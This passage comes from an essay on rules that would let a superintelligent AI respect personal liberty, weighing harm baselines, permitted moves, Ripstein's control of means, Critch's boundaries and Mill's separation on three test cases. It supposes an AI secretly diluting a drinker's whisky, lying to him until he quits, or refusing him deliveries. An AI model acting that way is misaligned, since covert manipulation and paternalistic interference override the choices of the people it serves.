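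Peleg points out that a person who sees the other's shirt before choosing can guarantee a match, a power the original right did not include. By the same reasoning, Bob could guarantee a difference if he chose second. A superintelligence could give him this power even if both dressed at the same moment, by predicting Ann's choice and telling him. To keep their rights equal, it would have to withhold some of its forecasts.

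Permitted moves can still lead to results that everyone dislikes. Peleg notes that with other preferences the shirt example becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what suits them best and both end up worse off. The 300,000 drinkers could be in this position if each prefers to drink regardless of what the others do, but would rather they all stayed sober than lose the hospitals. The remedy is to change which moves are permitted, for example with a rota. Peleg's own example is an office where nobody may smoke while a non-smoker is present.

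A right to make a move may also be of little use. Pattanaik and Xu observe that someone can have extensive rights and hardly any freedom, and that most rights to do something forbid others to punish the person for doing it. If the drinker's house shrinks every time he orders a bottle, his right to order one does him little good. A rule for the AI would therefore have to restrict its own moves as well as the drinker's.

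### Using someone else's bed

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein rejects harm as the test altogether. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), he imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out and takes a nap in your bed. The stranger brings his own pillowcase and damages nothing, and you never find out. You are no worse off, but Ripstein argues that the stranger has wronged you. Following Immanuel Kant, he reasons that your body and property are your means of pursuing your own purposes, and the stranger used your house and bed for his purposes without your permission. People can also wrong you by damaging your means, but not just by making the world less convenient for you.

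A follower of Mill could correctly reply that a law against entering other people's houses prevents plenty of harm, even if this visit did none. But this reply makes the wrong depend on what other intruders would do, and the nap seems wrong even if nobody ever repeats it.

Ripstein's principle firmly protects the drinker, because he uses only his own body, whisky and armchair. His sister's misery is real, but he has not used or damaged anything of hers. Better forecasts make no difference unless they reveal damage to somebody else's body or property. The principle also forbids a system from secretly watering down his whisky, even if he feels better for it.

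A rule against interfering with what belongs to a person gives a drinker much less protection if the AI system owns the distillery, the van and the road. The system could refuse to sell him whisky without interfering with anything he owns, although Mill would call this compulsion. Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009) gives part of an answer. It argues that a state must provide public roads, because otherwise people could leave their own land only with a neighbour's permission. A delivery network that everybody depends on is like a road in this respect, and its owner should not be able to close it to people because it disapproves of how they spend their evenings. People would still need some property of their own to pay for the goods it delivers.

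### Boundaries between a person and the world

Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI safety, has tried to define a person's sphere mathematically. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch divides the world into the inside of a living system (V), its actions (A), its perceptions (P) and the environment (E). Actions and perceptions together form the boundary, which could be a cell membrane or a fence around a garden. Infiltration is influence that gets in without passing through perception. At each moment t it is:

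I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Infiltration is the mutual information between the environment now and the system's next state and action, given the system's present state, actions and perceptions. It is zero if, once we know those three things, knowing the environment would not help us predict what the system will do next. Exfiltration is influence in the other direction, from inside the system to the environment, that does not pass through the system's actions.

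A boundary can be crossed without being violated. Critch gives the example of two single-celled creatures that open their membranes to exchange DNA, each by its own decision process. Whisky likewise crosses the drinker's boundary because he decided to drink it. If the system secretly weakens the whisky, what enters his body differs from what he perceived and chose. A rule against violating boundaries therefore covers the sort of secret interference that Stephen's definition of compulsion missed.

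But the formula doesn't count anything that arrives through perception. A system could lie to the drinker every evening until he gave up whisky, and the infiltration would be zero, because the lies reached him through his hearing. Critch suspects that rules for respecting boundaries tend to emerge wherever living systems interact, but calls this speculation. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* raises the further question of how an AI would detect people's boundaries. It suggests methods that infer causes from data, which might identify a man's skin more easily than they could determine whether his diary is part of him.

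### Living apart

Another approach is to reduce the effects by putting distance between people. In chapter IV of *On Liberty*, Mill discusses the Mormons, who had moved to Utah after mobs drove them out of other places. He strongly disapproved of polygamy, which he thought chained half of the community. But he thought outsiders had no right to suppress it as long as the settlers attacked nobody and allowed "perfect freedom of departure" to anyone dissatisfied. It mattered to him that they had moved somewhere remote, though he ignored the people who already lived there.

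The blogger Scott Alexander turned this into a general scheme in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagines an unlimited supply of new islands, where people who want to live in the same way can found a community together. A central government stops the islands from attacking or polluting one another and protects everyone's right to leave. It also lets each island keep out media it doesn't want, which would deal with harm by example.

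If the man lived on an island where everyone drank, his drinking would not raise a teetotaller's medical bills or offend his neighbours. But gathering people with the same habit can make its effects worse. If they all drank on the same night, the hospital would have no sober staff unless machines ran the wards. His sister would still worry about him and would also miss him.

Mill's principle already allowed the man to drink at home, so having to emigrate would be a loss. Leaving is also hard for children, people with sick relatives and anyone whose taste no one else shares. And if a superintelligence were the central government, the islands would be separate from one another but not from it. It would have to keep their records apart and stay out of their affairs, so it would also need one of the other rules.

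### Three cases

We can test these rules on the solitary drinker and two other people. One is a woman who keeps a dangerous pathogen at home for an experiment. She means no harm, but suppose the pathogen has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of escaping and killing a million people, an average of 100 deaths a year. The other is a man who refuses to share his medical records, although the system could use them to treat patients like him.

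| Rule | Drinking alone | Pathogen at home | Refusing to share data | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm compared with a default action | Harmless if his usual evening is the default | Harmful, with 100 expected deaths a year | Harmful to patients only if sharing is the default | Whoever picks the default decides the case |
| Harm compared with a default level of well-being | Harmful if his sister could expect a sober brother | No harm until somebody falls ill | Harmful if patients could expect his data | Makes harm depend on expectations, and finds it too late |
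| Penalty on the AI's side effects | The AI leaves him alone, if deliveries are routine | The AI pays nothing for standing by | Copying his files changes little, so it costs little | Restrains the AI but not dangerous people |
| Permitted moves | Allowed | Forbidden if the list leaves it out | Allowed | Doesn't say what belongs on the list |
| Control of one's own means | Allowed | Wrongs nobody until it escapes, without a further rule on risk | Allowed | Gives little to people who own little |
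| Boundaries | Allowed | A violation once it infects someone | Protects his files, but not what his behaviour reveals | Lets lies and manipulation through |
| Separation | Allowed on an island that accepts it | Dangerous wherever people travel | Allowed on an island that keeps no records | Makes people move to keep a freedom |

The woman with the pathogen causes the most trouble for the rules that ignore effects, because until something escapes she has used only her own kitchen and crossed nobody's boundary. Each of these rules therefore needs something like the risk thresholds discussed earlier. Separation handles the case even worse. After an accident, people leaving her island would spread the disease, so the central government would have to suspend the right to leave just when people most wanted to use it. Beckers and colleagues also developed a quantitative account of harm, which may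 suit such cases better than the definition in the table.

The case of the man with the medical records is harder for the rules that measure effects. If harm is measured against a baseline of sharing, he harms patients by doing nothing, and the system could create the same kind of harm by making any other service the baseline. The rules based on rights let him refuse, but they do not guarantee him privacy, since other people's data may reveal much of what he wants to hide. To guarantee it, a rule would have to stop the system from inferring this information, rather than stop other people from sharing their data.

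The best combination is probably to consider effects when deciding which acts to permit, and then to ignore them in individual cases, as the hospital did with presents and Peleg's office does with smoke. A list made this way could forbid keeping dangerous pathogens at home but let people withhold their records and drink in private. The system would then deliver the whisky without working out who might be slightly worse off.
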